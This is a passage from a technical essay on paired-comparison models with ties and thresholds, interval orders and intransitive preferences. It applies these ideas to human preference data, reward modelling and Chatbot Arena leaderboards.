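The leaderboard's intervals represent uncertainty about the scores, not voters' difficulty in telling answers apart. Two older models of paired comparisons estimate how often people say "neither". P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published theirs in 1967. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain its motivation: a judge whose perception isn't sharp enough to detect a small difference will declare a tie. The model subtracts a threshold η, which is at least zero, from the gap in the Bradley–Terry formula:

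$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b)-\eta)}}$$

The formula for P(b ≻ a) is the same with a and b exchanged, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. In each comparison, the judge in effect perceives the gap r(a) − r(b) plus random noise. The judge chooses a if the perceived gap is above η, chooses b if it is below −η, and otherwise declares a tie.

Without noise, the judge would prefer a to b exactly when r(a) > r(b) + η, which is Luce's semiorder rule. The probabilities of the noisy answers still determine that semiorder, because P(a ≻ b) exceeds one half exactly when r(a) − r(b) exceeds η. But a single round of answers may not form a semiorder, because of the noise.

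R. R. Davidson's model of 1970 doesn't start from perception. It keeps the Bradley–Terry rule that the ratio of a's wins to b's wins depends only on their scores, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. This gives

$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}+\nu\sqrt{e^{r(a)}e^{r(b)}}}$$

where ν controls how common ties are. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* places the two in a wider family of models for ordered answers. In its classification, the Rao–Kupper model is a cumulative link model, which divides one noisy scale at fixed points. Davidson's is an adjacent categories model, which compares the odds of neighbouring answers such as "a wins" and "tie".

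Chen and colleagues choose parameters that make evenly matched items tie half the time, which corresponds to η = 1.10 and ν = 2 in the formulas above. The models then disagree about unequal items. Rounded to whole percentages, they predict:

| r(a) − r(b) | Rao–Kupper: a wins / tie / b wins | Davidson: a wins / tie / b wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 / 50 / 25 | 25 / 50 / 25 |
| 1 | 48 / 42 / 11 | 39 / 47 / 14 |
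| 3 | 87 / 11 / 2 | 67 / 30 / 3 |

With ν = 2, Davidson's formula also describes a process with no threshold. Suppose a judge makes two independent forced choices, each following the Bradley–Terry model with half the gap, and reports a tie if the choices disagree. The results have exactly the probabilities in the last column. Recorded ties alone therefore don't prove that a judge has a threshold, but the share of ties among clearly unequal items can help a researcher choose between the models.

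The models also give different estimates from the same ties. Edwards revives an objection by the statistician H. A. David that in Davidson's model, ties between two players have no effect on the estimated ratio of their strengths. If one player wins 48 games and loses 24, with no draws, the estimated ratio is 2. If the same player instead wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32, the player's points are unchanged, counting a draw as half a win, but the estimated ratio is 4. The Rao–Kupper formula gives about 2.5 for the second set of results, because in that model many draws are evidence that the players are close.

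Edwards recommends first estimating the strengths in a way that agrees with counting a draw as half a win, then estimating how often draws occur. Davidson's model is less troubling as a method of ranking. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that when every pair meets equally often, the model orders the competitors by points, with two for a win and one for a tie.

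Both original models have only one parameter for ties, which is often not enough. In chess, draws become more frequent as the average strength of the two players rises, and *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) extends the standard models to allow for this. Ameli and colleagues found a similar problem in Chatbot Arena data from September 2024, which contained 1,374,996 comparisons among 129 language models. Ties made up 20.4 per cent of the comparisons, and the original models' errors on them exceeded 10 per cent.

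Ameli and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a threshold for each pair, built from a smaller set of parameters, and cut the errors in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude. However, the version they used for their main ranking has 20 tie parameters per language model, or 2,580 in total, for 3,455 compared pairs. With so many parameters, a close fit to the observed ties is weak evidence about where the thresholds come from. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) has since used the same model to rank recommendation systems from synthetic preferences.

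### A width for each item

If the threshold can vary freely from pair to pair, the preferences may not form an interval order or even be transitive. Suppose a, b and c score 2, 1 and 0, and the threshold is 0.5 for a and b, 0.5 for b and c, and 3 for a and c. Then a ≻ b and b ≻ c, but the comparison between a and c is undecided.

Ameli and colleagues compute the threshold for each pair by adding a contribution from each competitor, weighted according to the opponent. If the weights were constant, each competitor x would have a single half-width h(x), and the threshold for a pair (a, b) would be h(a) + h(b). They did not fit this constant-weight version, and the derivation below goes beyond their paper.

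Let L(x) = r(x) − h(x) and U(x) = r(x) + h(x), with no half-width below zero. Write σ for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and set

P(a ≻ b) = σ(L(a) − U(b)).

This probability exceeds one half exactly when L(a) > U(b). A researcher who knew the true frequencies could therefore recover the interval order by ranking a above b whenever a wins more than half of all answers, with ties included in the total. A higher cut-off also gives an interval order, because it has the same effect as widening every interval by the same amount.

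The formula is usable only if the two win probabilities never sum to more than 1, since a tie has the remaining probability. Let A = L(a) − U(b) and B = L(b) − U(a). Then A + B = −2[h(a) + h(b)], which is never positive, so B ≤ −A. Since σ is increasing, σ(B) ≤ σ(−A) = 1 − σ(A). The probability of a tie is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if both intervals are points.

One pair of items reveals only the sum of the two half-widths. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), so the log-odds of the two wins are A and B, and minus half their sum is h(a) + h(b). Call this sum T(a, b). If people have also compared a with c and b with c, the half-widths separate:

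$$h(a)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[T(a,b)+T(a,c)-T(b,c)\right]$$

The formulas for h(b) and h(c) have the same form. For example, suppose the long-run frequencies are:

| Pair | First item wins | Tie | Second item wins | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 62.2% | 19.5% | 18.2% | 0.5 |
| a, c | 33.2% | 51.4% | 15.4% | 1.2 |
| b, c | 14.2% | 54.8% | 31.0% | 1.3 |

These give half-widths of 0.2 for a, 0.3 for b and 1.0 for c. The gap between two scores is half the difference between the pair's log-odds, so a is 1.0 above b and 0.5 above c. If b's score is 0, the intervals are [0.8, 1.2] for a, [−0.3, 0.3] for b and [−0.5, 1.5] for c. The only strict preference is a ≻ b, and c is hard to compare with either.

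A list of preferences alone doesn't determine these lengths, but here the noise provides a unit. When two items are compared, raising one item's half-width by 1 divides each item's odds of winning by e, or about 2.7. This measurement depends on the logistic formula and on equal noise for every pair. In the fullest version of Ameli and colleagues' model, the noise level also varies between pairs. The gap at which item a wins more than half the time is then no longer a sum of one amount from each item, so an interval order is no longer guaranteed.

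Four items provide a test. They have six pairs but only four half-widths, so the model requires

T(a, b) + T(c, d) = T(a, c) + T(b, d) = T(a, d) + T(b, c).

No assignment of half-widths will fit if the observed ties clearly violate these equations, or if the formula for a half-width gives a clearly negative number.

Whether the data can determine the half-widths also depends on which items are compared. If a dataset compares poems only with speeches, adding 0.1 to every poem's half-width and subtracting 0.1 from every speech's changes no predicted frequency, provided no half-width becomes negative. Comparing two poems with each other and with the same speech rules out this shift.

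### What forced choices hide

All of these calculations require a form that lets annotators report a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that without this option, an annotator who would have reported a tie picks either answer with equal probability. The chance of choosing *a* is then the Rao–Kupper probability that *a* wins plus half the probability of a tie. If *a* is 1 point better than *b* and η is 1.10, annotators choose *a* 68 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model, which has no threshold, fits the same frequency with a gap of only 0.77 points.

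Comparing more pairs doesn't solve the problem unless the researcher already knows the shape of the noise. Write d for the true gap r(a) − r(b). Under Liu and colleagues' assumption, the probability of choosing a in a forced choice works out as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(d-\eta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(d+\eta).$$

Forced choices can't distinguish a judge who guesses when the perceived gap is within a threshold η from a judge who has no threshold but noisier perception. The two would produce exactly the same choice frequencies if the second judge's extra noise added η to the perceived gap or subtracted η from it, with equal probability, before each choice.

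If the researcher assumes logistic noise, the threshold has a detectable but small effect on the choice rates. With η = 1.10, suppose a is 1 point above b and b is 1 point above c. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the two neighbouring pairs predicts that annotators choose a over c 82.3 per cent of the time, while the true figure is 83.4 per cent. Detecting a difference of about one percentage point takes thousands of answers per pair, and a slightly different noise curve would explain it equally well.

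Psychologists face the same problem in experiments on perception. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, use a model with the same three zones as Rao and Kupper's, but with normally distributed noise and an undecided zone that need not be centred on zero. They note that the standard model of forced choice assumes observers can always tell which stimulus is stronger, even though experimenters tell them to guess when they can't.

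Judges may not split their guesses evenly. Suppose two equal items would tie half the time, and the judge always picks the first one shown when they tie. The first item then wins 75 per cent of forced choices, the same as if it were 1.10 points better. Alternating the order cancels this bias in the average, but it doesn't reveal how often the judge was undecided. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana recommend adding a third response for indecision, which gave more accurate estimates in their simulations than either forced choice or a "same or different" question.

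Forced-choice data can favour a model without a threshold even if observers are sometimes undecided, because a threshold with guessing can look like ordinary noise. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* fits the indecision model and a model with no undecided zone to 19 groups of responses that showed a decisional bias. On a criterion that penalises extra parameters, the simpler model did better in all but one group, and in every group when the indecision model's undecided zone was symmetric. This is a good reason to use the simpler model to predict such choices, but it is weak evidence about whether the observers were ever undecided.

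### Sampling error and real thresholds

An interval that represents sampling error shrinks as data accumulates. If two nearly equal items are compared in n forced choices, the standard error of the estimated gap between their scores is about 2/√n, or 0.2 after 100 answers and 0.02 after 10,000. A researcher needs about 6,100 answers to bring the margin of a 95 per cent interval for the gap down to 0.05, which corresponds to a win rate of 51.25 per cent. If the model is correct and its true scores all differ, enough data will separate every pair and turn the interval order into an ordinary ranking.

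Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes this effect. In May 2026 the site began counting votes from a new kind of comparison, and expected the extra votes to tighten the confidence intervals. But the site discards comparisons that the visitor skips, so every added vote is a clear choice and there is no record of how often visitors couldn't decide. The site also had to correct for a bias towards the model on the left.

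Collecting more answers doesn't shrink a perceptual threshold. The estimate of η or h(x) becomes more accurate, but it approaches the judge's actual threshold rather than zero. When the source of an interval is unclear, the researcher can collect four times as many answers from similar judges. The interval will shrink by about half if it comes from sampling error and stay about the same if it reflects a real threshold.

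Thresholds estimated from data have sampling error, so a researcher may want to be confident that L(a) exceeds U(b) before counting a as better. But testing each pair for this is another difference test, and it can produce a two-plus-two pattern even if the judge's true preferences form an interval order. To guarantee an interval order, the researcher can lower each L(x) and raise each U(x) by that endpoint's margin of error and compare the widened intervals. This again leaves more pairs undecided.

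## Do people's choices fit interval orders?

An interval order cannot contain a cycle, so it can't describe people whose strict preferences reliably run in one. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce such cycles in the laboratory with five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
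| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize written as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the table, and the better chance of winning when the gambles were far apart.

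Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a preliminary session. The eight who chose in this way came back for five weekly sessions and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with no option of a tie. Participant 1 chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but also chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. Six of the eight participants' majority choices formed a cycle. For five of them, Tversky's test rejected chance as the explanation at the 5 per cent level.

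In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen of 36 students passed the screening, and Tversky fitted the spacing of the scores to each one's apparent threshold. About 31 per cent of their triples were intransitive, compared with the 20 per cent he would expect from people with transitive majorities. None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive. One said he must have made a mistake somewhere, but called the rule behind such choices reasonable when Tversky explained it.

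These figures don't show how common cycles are, since Tversky selected people who had already shown the pattern. The results also depended on the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning.

### Lexicographic semiorders

The rule that Tversky had in mind compares two options on the most important attribute first. If the difference exceeds a threshold, that attribute decides. Otherwise the next attribute decides. He called this a lexicographic semiorder. In his example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so a difference of up to three points doesn't count and the more experienced candidate wins. Suppose there are three candidates:

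| Candidate | Intelligence score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 120 | 6 |
| y | 123 | 4 |
| z | 126 | 2 |

The employer prefers x to y and y to z for their experience, but prefers z to x because six points is a noticeable difference. These preferences form the cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x.

A lexicographic semiorder is therefore not always a semiorder, or even an interval order. Intelligence alone gives a semiorder, in which z ≻ x and the other two pairs are undecided, as with the three cups of coffee. The cycle appears when those two pairs are decided by experience, which gives x ≻ y and y ≻ z. Any interval order that isn't a weak order can turn into a cycle in this way, because it contains a decided pair and a third item that is undecided against both members of the pair.

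We can't tell from Tversky's forced choices whether his participants preferred the larger prize or only used it to break a tie. One participant explained that the difference between neighbouring gambles was small, "so I would pick the one with the higher payoff". If allowed to answer "neither", this person might have left the neighbouring pairs undecided and still preferred e to a, which fits a semiorder. If the preference for larger prizes was real, the cycle would have remained even with that option.

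Tversky also considered a broader class of rules in which people compare options one attribute at a time, convert each difference into an advantage, and add the advantages. He proved that with three or more attributes, such choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the difference in subjective value. A threshold breaks this proportionality because it treats small differences as zero. Thresholds on separate attributes can therefore produce cycles, which a threshold on an option's overall value cannot do.

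Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, fit a noisy version of Tversky's rule to recorded choices. Their model learns several reward functions in order of priority, each with its own threshold, and applies the Rao–Kupper formula to each. A lower-priority reward affects a choice only to the extent that the options tie on every higher-priority reward. Their examples are inspired by cancer treatment and organ transplantation, where clinicians pursue several goals at once.

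Psychologists disagree about whether people use such rules. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy over Tversky's conclusion to his statistical analysis, which they say did not allow participants to have different true preference orders. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests of the whole family of lexicographic semiorders for risky choices and found few people whose answers fit any semiorder in the family. His own model of attention predicted the most frequent patterns of answers.

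### One order with errors, or many orders

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that cyclic majorities need not come from cyclic preferences. In their example, a student offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. She chooses the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two thirds of the time. Yet she always chooses the place closer to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in three buildings, so she has three rankings, and each is transitive.

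Tversky's test suits a person with one fixed order who sometimes makes errors. If errors are less common than correct answers on every pair, the majorities reveal the order and can't form a cycle. Psychologists call this condition on majorities weak stochastic transitivity. A random preference model, also known as a mixture model, instead supposes that the person draws an order R with probability π(R) before each answer and then answers faithfully. The probability of choosing a over b is the total probability of the orders that rank a higher:

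$$P(a \succ b)=\sum_{R:\; a \succ_R b}\pi(R)$$

The model puts no limits on the distribution π, but it still limits the choice probabilities. Suppose every possible order is a ranking without ties. For each ranking, count 1 if a ≻ b, add 1 if b ≻ c, and subtract 1 if a ≻ c. The total never exceeds 1, because a ranking that earns both points must also lose one. Averaging over the rankings gives

$$P(a \succ b)+P(b \succ c)-P(a \succ c)\le 1.$$

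With forced choices among up to five items, a mixture of rankings can produce a set of choice probabilities if and only if the triangle inequality holds for every ordered triple.

Jim's adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another student's adviser chooses the alumni center over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70 per cent. These majorities are transitive, so one ranking with errors can explain them, but no mixture of rankings can, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above 1. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other, as *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* also notes when it applies both to language models.

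The conclusions drawn from Tversky's own data depend on the test used. Participant 1 violates six triangle inequalities. For example, the frequencies for a over c, c over e and a over e give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. But the violations are small given only 20 answers per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues calculate a p value of 0.34, which is no evidence against a mixture of rankings. Only one of the eight participants shows a significant violation.

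Tversky's original test also has a technical fault. Its statistic doesn't follow the usual chi-square distribution when the best-fitting probabilities lie on the boundary of what a model allows. Regenwetter and colleagues report that Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found only one of Tversky's violations significant. They also report that a 2005 Bayesian comparison by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson favoured Tversky's conclusion, but object that it didn't include mixtures of rankings.

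They then ran the experiment again with 18 people and no screening. Each person made 20 choices on every pair in three sets of five gambles: Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, cash gambles with equal average winnings, and gambles for goods such as movie rentals. Only two of the 54 data sets, both from the same person, violated the triangle inequalities significantly, which is about the number expected by chance at the 5 per cent level.

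How much this shows depends on the test's power to detect violations. In a simulation, the test rejected the model for 76.6 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that no mixture of rankings can produce. But many of these sets break the inequalities by a wide margin, so the test may still miss violations as mild as those of participant 1.

Counting cycles is a poor substitute for the test. If Jim's adviser drew a new ranking for each question, her answers to one round of three questions would form a cycle a third of the time, even though every ranking is transitive. In the new experiment, the two sets of data with significant violations contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples out of a possible 100, while the other 52 sets contained between 0 and 55. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) object for a similar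 reason to a numerical index of intransitivity that isn't based on a model of choice.

A good fit doesn't prove that each momentary preference is transitive. Someone who alternates between the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a and its reverse chooses each item in a pair half the time, and so does someone who draws one of the six rankings of a, b and c at random. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might explain their data, but consider that explanation less parsimonious. Their statistical analysis also assumes that answers are independent, which would be wrong for a person who keeps one ranking for a whole session and then switches. The researchers put other gambles between repeated questions to make this assumption more plausible.

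*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the same inequalities to people with brain damage, using 15 choices for each pair from a set of five items. It reports that their preferences varied but stayed transitive. A simple count of inconsistent answers would not clearly distinguish variable preferences from intransitive ones.

### Order polytopes

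Mixtures of rankings have no undecided pairs, so they can't test interval orders directly. For that, the experimenter has to allow the answer "neither" and let the person draw interval orders instead of rankings. The interval condition then gives a new inequality. If a ≻ b and c ≻ d, an interval order must also contain a ≻ d or c ≻ b, so averaging as before gives

$$P(a \succ b)+P(c \succ d)-P(a \succ d)-P(c \succ b)\le 1.$$

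Suppose a person prefers one birthday poem to the other 90 per cent of the time, and one speech to the other just as often. When comparing a poem with a speech, the person answers "neither" 80 per cent of the time and chooses each one 10 per cent of the time. The left side is then 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.6, so no mixture of interval orders can produce these answers.

A different inequality separates interval orders from weak orders. If a ≻ c in a weak order, then a ≻ b or b ≻ c, so a mixture of weak orders requires P(a ≻ c) ≤ P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ c). A coffee drinker violates this if they prefer the first of three cups to the last 80 per cent of the time, but report a preference between neighbouring cups only 20 per cent of the time. A mixture of interval orders can produce those answers. Clear preferences between distant items and many ties between close ones, as in this example, would be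 evidence that modelling people's preferences requires intervals.

Four items make 12 ordered pairs, so a person's choice probabilities are 12 numbers, or one point in a 12-dimensional space. If a person always answers from the same interval order, every probability is 0 or 1, so each interval order gives one point. Mixtures of interval orders fill the region that has these points as its corners. This region is called a polytope, and its flat sides are called facets. The full set of inequalities that the probabilities must satisfy has one inequality for each facet.

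Davis-Stober and colleagues report that the interval-order polytope for four items has 191 facets. The semiorder polytope has 563, although it has fewer corners. With more items, the numbers soon become unmanageable. The weak-order polytope for five items has 75,834 facets, and the polytope of rankings for eight items has at least 488,602,996.

Davis-Stober and colleagues avoid listing the facets by turning each interval order into a path through a network. The path tracks a marker moving up the scale of values. At any moment, each item's interval is wholly above the marker, contains it, or is wholly below it. The network has one point for each combination of these states, which makes 3ⁿ points for n items. The marker passes one interval endpoint at a time, and each of these steps is an arrow from one point to another. Every interval order gives at least one path from "all above" to "all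 below".

A probability distribution over interval orders then becomes one unit of flow divided among the paths. The flow must never be negative, and the amount entering each intermediate point must equal the amount leaving it. P(a ≻ b) is the total flow along the steps where the marker enters a's interval with b's already below it. To test the model, a computer looks for a flow that reproduces the choice probabilities. The number of inequalities equals the number of arrows:

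| Items | Facets of the interval-order polytope | Inequalities in the network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 191 | 216 |
| 5 | at least 759 | 810 |
| 6 | at least 5,557 | 2,916 |
| 7 | at least 63,839 | 10,206 |

The network makes larger sets feasible, but its size still more than triples with each added item. For 20 items it would have about 46 billion arrows. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that any description of the same general type must grow exponentially. Their network for semiorders grows even faster because the intervals have equal lengths, so the marker must leave them in the order it entered them. The network therefore has to record that order for the intervals that contain the marker.

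### Tests with ties allowed

The difficulty of describing the polytopes has limited the experiments. According to Davis-Stober and colleagues, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober used five options per set in the first test of the weak-order model, published in 2012. For the semiorder and interval-order models, they used only four, because nobody had a full list of inequalities for five. They published that work in *Ternary Paired Comparisons Induced by Semi- or Interval Order Preferences* (2011), where "ternary" means that people could choose the first option, the second, or neither.

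Regenwetter and colleagues report that mixtures of weak orders account for choices among five options when people can answer "neither". Every weak order is an interval order, so mixtures of interval orders fit these choices too, but the result doesn't show that interval orders are needed. Gambles like Tversky's are also a weak test of the difference between weak and interval orders, because he designed them to trade the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, not to form a series of barely distinguishable options like Luce's cups.

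Since the larger model always fits at least as well, researchers need a comparison that penalises flexibility. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe one based on Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one model over another. The researcher draws many sets of choice probabilities at random, first from a distribution that ignores the data and then from one updated with the data. Dividing the share of updated draws that satisfy a model's inequalities by the share of original draws that do gives the Bayes factor in favour of that model over one with no restrictions.

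If a strict model allows 5 per cent of the original draws and 60 per cent of the updated ones, its Bayes factor is 12. A looser model that allows 50 per cent of the original draws can't have a Bayes factor above 2, even if it allows every updated draw. A mixture of interval orders therefore gains support over a mixture of weak orders only if the data favour the extra probabilities it allows.

### Fitting one interval order to inconsistent answers

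A researcher may want one interval order that summarises the data instead of a distribution over many. A simple criterion is to choose the order that disagrees with the fewest answers, where an undecided pair disagrees with every answer that picks a winner. Suppose ten readers compare the two poems, a and b, and the two speeches, c and d:

| Pair | First item better | Neither | Second item better |
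|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| c, d | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| a, d | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| c, b | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| a, c | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| b, d | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Taking the most common answer for each pair gives the two-plus-two pattern, which disagrees with 10 of the 60 answers. Adding a ≻ d produces the interval order with the fewest disagreements, 12. Adding c ≻ b or removing c ≻ d would give 16, and removing a ≻ b would give 18. The counts therefore give a reason to prefer adding a ≻ d, which a list of preferences without counts would not. But six of the ten readers saw no winner between a and d, so the fitted order includes a preference that most of them didn't report.

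Other methods use the same criterion. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* finds the ranking closest to a person's choices by counting, for each choice, how many available options rank above the chosen one. When every menu is a pair, this count equals the number of choices that contradict the ranking. If the readers disagree, one order may describe none of them well. *Extracting preference relations from data* instead groups forced-choice answers into clusters, each centred on a transitive relation.

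Davis-Stober and colleagues use their network for distributions, but it can also find the single interval order that best fits the answers. When the marker enters a's interval, a becomes better than every item already below the marker. The weight of that step is the number of answers that disagree with these new preferences, minus the number that would disagree if the pairs were undecided. The path with the lowest total weight gives the best-fitting order. The network has 393,660 steps for ten items, which a computer can check quickly, and about 143 million for 15.

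No method is likely to find the best fit quickly for every large set of items. Finding the ranking without ties that disagrees with the fewest answers is the linear ordering problem, which is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of items. Fitting an interval order by the same criterion is at least as hard. If all the answers are forced choices, an undecided pair disagrees with every answer about it, so turning an interval order into a ranking that keeps its strict preferences never makes the fit worse. An interval order therefore can't fit forced choices better than the best ranking does by this criterion, and a program that always found the best interval order would also solve the linear ordering problem.

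Interval orders can also fit too easily. In the example of the ten readers, the best weak order puts a and c together above b and d, and disagrees with 18 answers, compared with 12 for the best interval order. Whenever the best interval order isn't a weak order, it is guaranteed to fit better, even if the difference comes from a few careless answers. It's fairer to fit both kinds of order to half the answers and count their disagreements with the other half. The best interval order in the example is also a semiorder, so a single threshold is enough and the interval lengths don't need to vary.

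Allowing several orders makes overfitting easier still, because a researcher can explain almost any inconsistency by adding another order. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, addresses this by minimising the number of preferences and the number of unexplained choices together. The method adds an order only if it explains enough additional choices, and it treats the remaining inconsistencies as errors.

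## What if the preferences run in cycles?

Strict preference in an interval order is always transitive, so no intervals can represent the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a. Treating one pair, such as c and a, as undecided doesn't solve the problem, because a ≻ b and b ≻ c together imply a ≻ c, the opposite of what the person said. An interval order with only stated preferences can therefore include just one of the three. The alternative is to reverse one preference and keep the other two.

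### Cycles from a majority vote

A group can produce a cycle even if every member has a consistent ranking. Suppose three annotators rank three answers from best to worst:

- a, b, c
- b, c, a
- c, a, b

Two of the three people rank a above b, two rank b above c, and two rank c above a. The adviser in the previous section switched between three such rankings, whereas here each person holds one. Developers usually pool the answers of many annotators, so their data can contain majority cycles even if every annotator is consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same win rates to show that no scalar reward can fit all three pairs. Because the win rates are symmetric, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers equal scores and predicts 50 per cent for each pair, although the majority's share is 67 per cent.

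A higher cut-off on the win rate can hide a three-item cycle. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the three majorities can't average more than two thirds. If only majorities above two thirds count as strict preferences, no three-item cycles remain, but four items can still form a cycle with majorities of 75 per cent.

The remaining preferences may still not form an interval order. Suppose four of ten annotators rank the answers a, b, c; three rank them b, c, a; and three rank them c, a, b. Then a beats b and b beats c 70 per cent of the time each, while c beats a 60 per cent of the time. A cut-off of two thirds gives a ≻ b and b ≻ c but leaves a and c undecided, so the resulting relation is not transitive.

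Whether a reward model can express a group's preferences also depends on how it represents the answers. If its internal representation merges two answers, they must get the same score. Dong and colleagues divide the avoidable loss into a part due to merging answers and a part due to preferences no score can fit. A finer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing more cycles. In their experiments, which included joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot dialogues, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

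Cycles alone can't explain that result if each finer representation keeps all the distinctions of the coarser one. The reward model could then score the answers as before, without using the new detail, so its best possible fit can't get worse. Any rise in the total must come from limits on the scores or from imperfect fitting.

### The cycle-sum criterion

The Bradley–Terry model can fail even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. For example, if people choose a over b 60 per cent of the time and b over c 60 per cent of the time, the model adds the two log-odds and predicts that they choose a over c 69 per cent of the time. If they actually choose a over c 60 per cent of the time, the model is wrong, even though the majorities rank a above b and b above c.

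For these figures, a cut-off below 60 per cent gives a ≻ b ≻ c and a ≻ c, and a higher one leaves every pair undecided. Both results are weak orders, and therefore interval orders.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact test of whether Bradley–Terry scores can fit every win rate. For each closed loop of comparisons, such as a with b, b with c, and c with a, the test adds up the log-odds that each item beats the next. If the compared pairs form a connected network, such scores exist if and only if every sum is zero.

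If scores exist, the log-odds around a loop of three items are r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a), which sum to zero. Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, we can set one item's score to zero and find every other item's score by adding the log-odds along a chain of comparisons that leads to it. Two chains to the same item form a loop, so both give the same score.

| a over b | b over c | c over a | Sum of log-odds | Majority cycle? |
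|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 31% | 0 | no |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 0.41 | no |
| 67% | 67% | 67% | 2.08 | yes |

A sum other than zero shows that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, but not that anyone's preferences, or the majority's, run in a cycle.

Xing explains such misfits by limited attention. People may split almost evenly because two answers are equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose a is truly better than b, and b is truly better than c. People choose a over b, and a over c, only 60 per cent of the time because its merits are hard to see, but they choose b over c 88 per cent of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by their average win rate, which is 64 per cent for b and 60 per cent for a, so it puts b first.

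With a cut-off of 75 per cent, these figures give the interval order in which b ≻ c and a is undecided against both. A wide interval for a is a better description than a middling score of how hard a is to judge, but it doesn't show that a is the best answer.

### How cyclic are real votes?

To see whether human votes pass this test, Xing analysed 57,477 Chatbot Arena comparisons between 64 language models. Visitors declared a tie in 31 per cent of the comparisons. Xing dropped the ties and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

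The part of the log-odds that no scores could fit made up 4.2 per cent of their total squared size. In simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true, sampling noise alone produced 2.5 per cent on average and rarely produced a share as large as the observed one (p = 0.008). This share measures the size of the misfit, not how often cycles occur. No single loop of three models stood out, and the votes pool many people and prompts.

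The misfit is also small. After a rough correction for noise, Xing puts the loss at 0.0013 bits per comparison. For fairly evenly matched pairs, that corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the win rate.

The evidence weakened (p = 0.06) when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both sides. Dropping ties can also cause a misfit with the Bradley–Terry model by itself. Suppose judges follow the Rao–Kupper model with a threshold of 1.10, and a, b and c score 2, 1 and 0. When they pick a winner, a beats b 81.3 per cent of the time, b beats c equally often, and a beats c 94.3 per cent of the time. From the first two rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts 95.0 per cent for the last pair, and the log-odds around the loop sum to 0.14 instead of zero. Xing concludes that no scalar score could generate the Arena win rates, but a score combined with a threshold would also fail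 this test.

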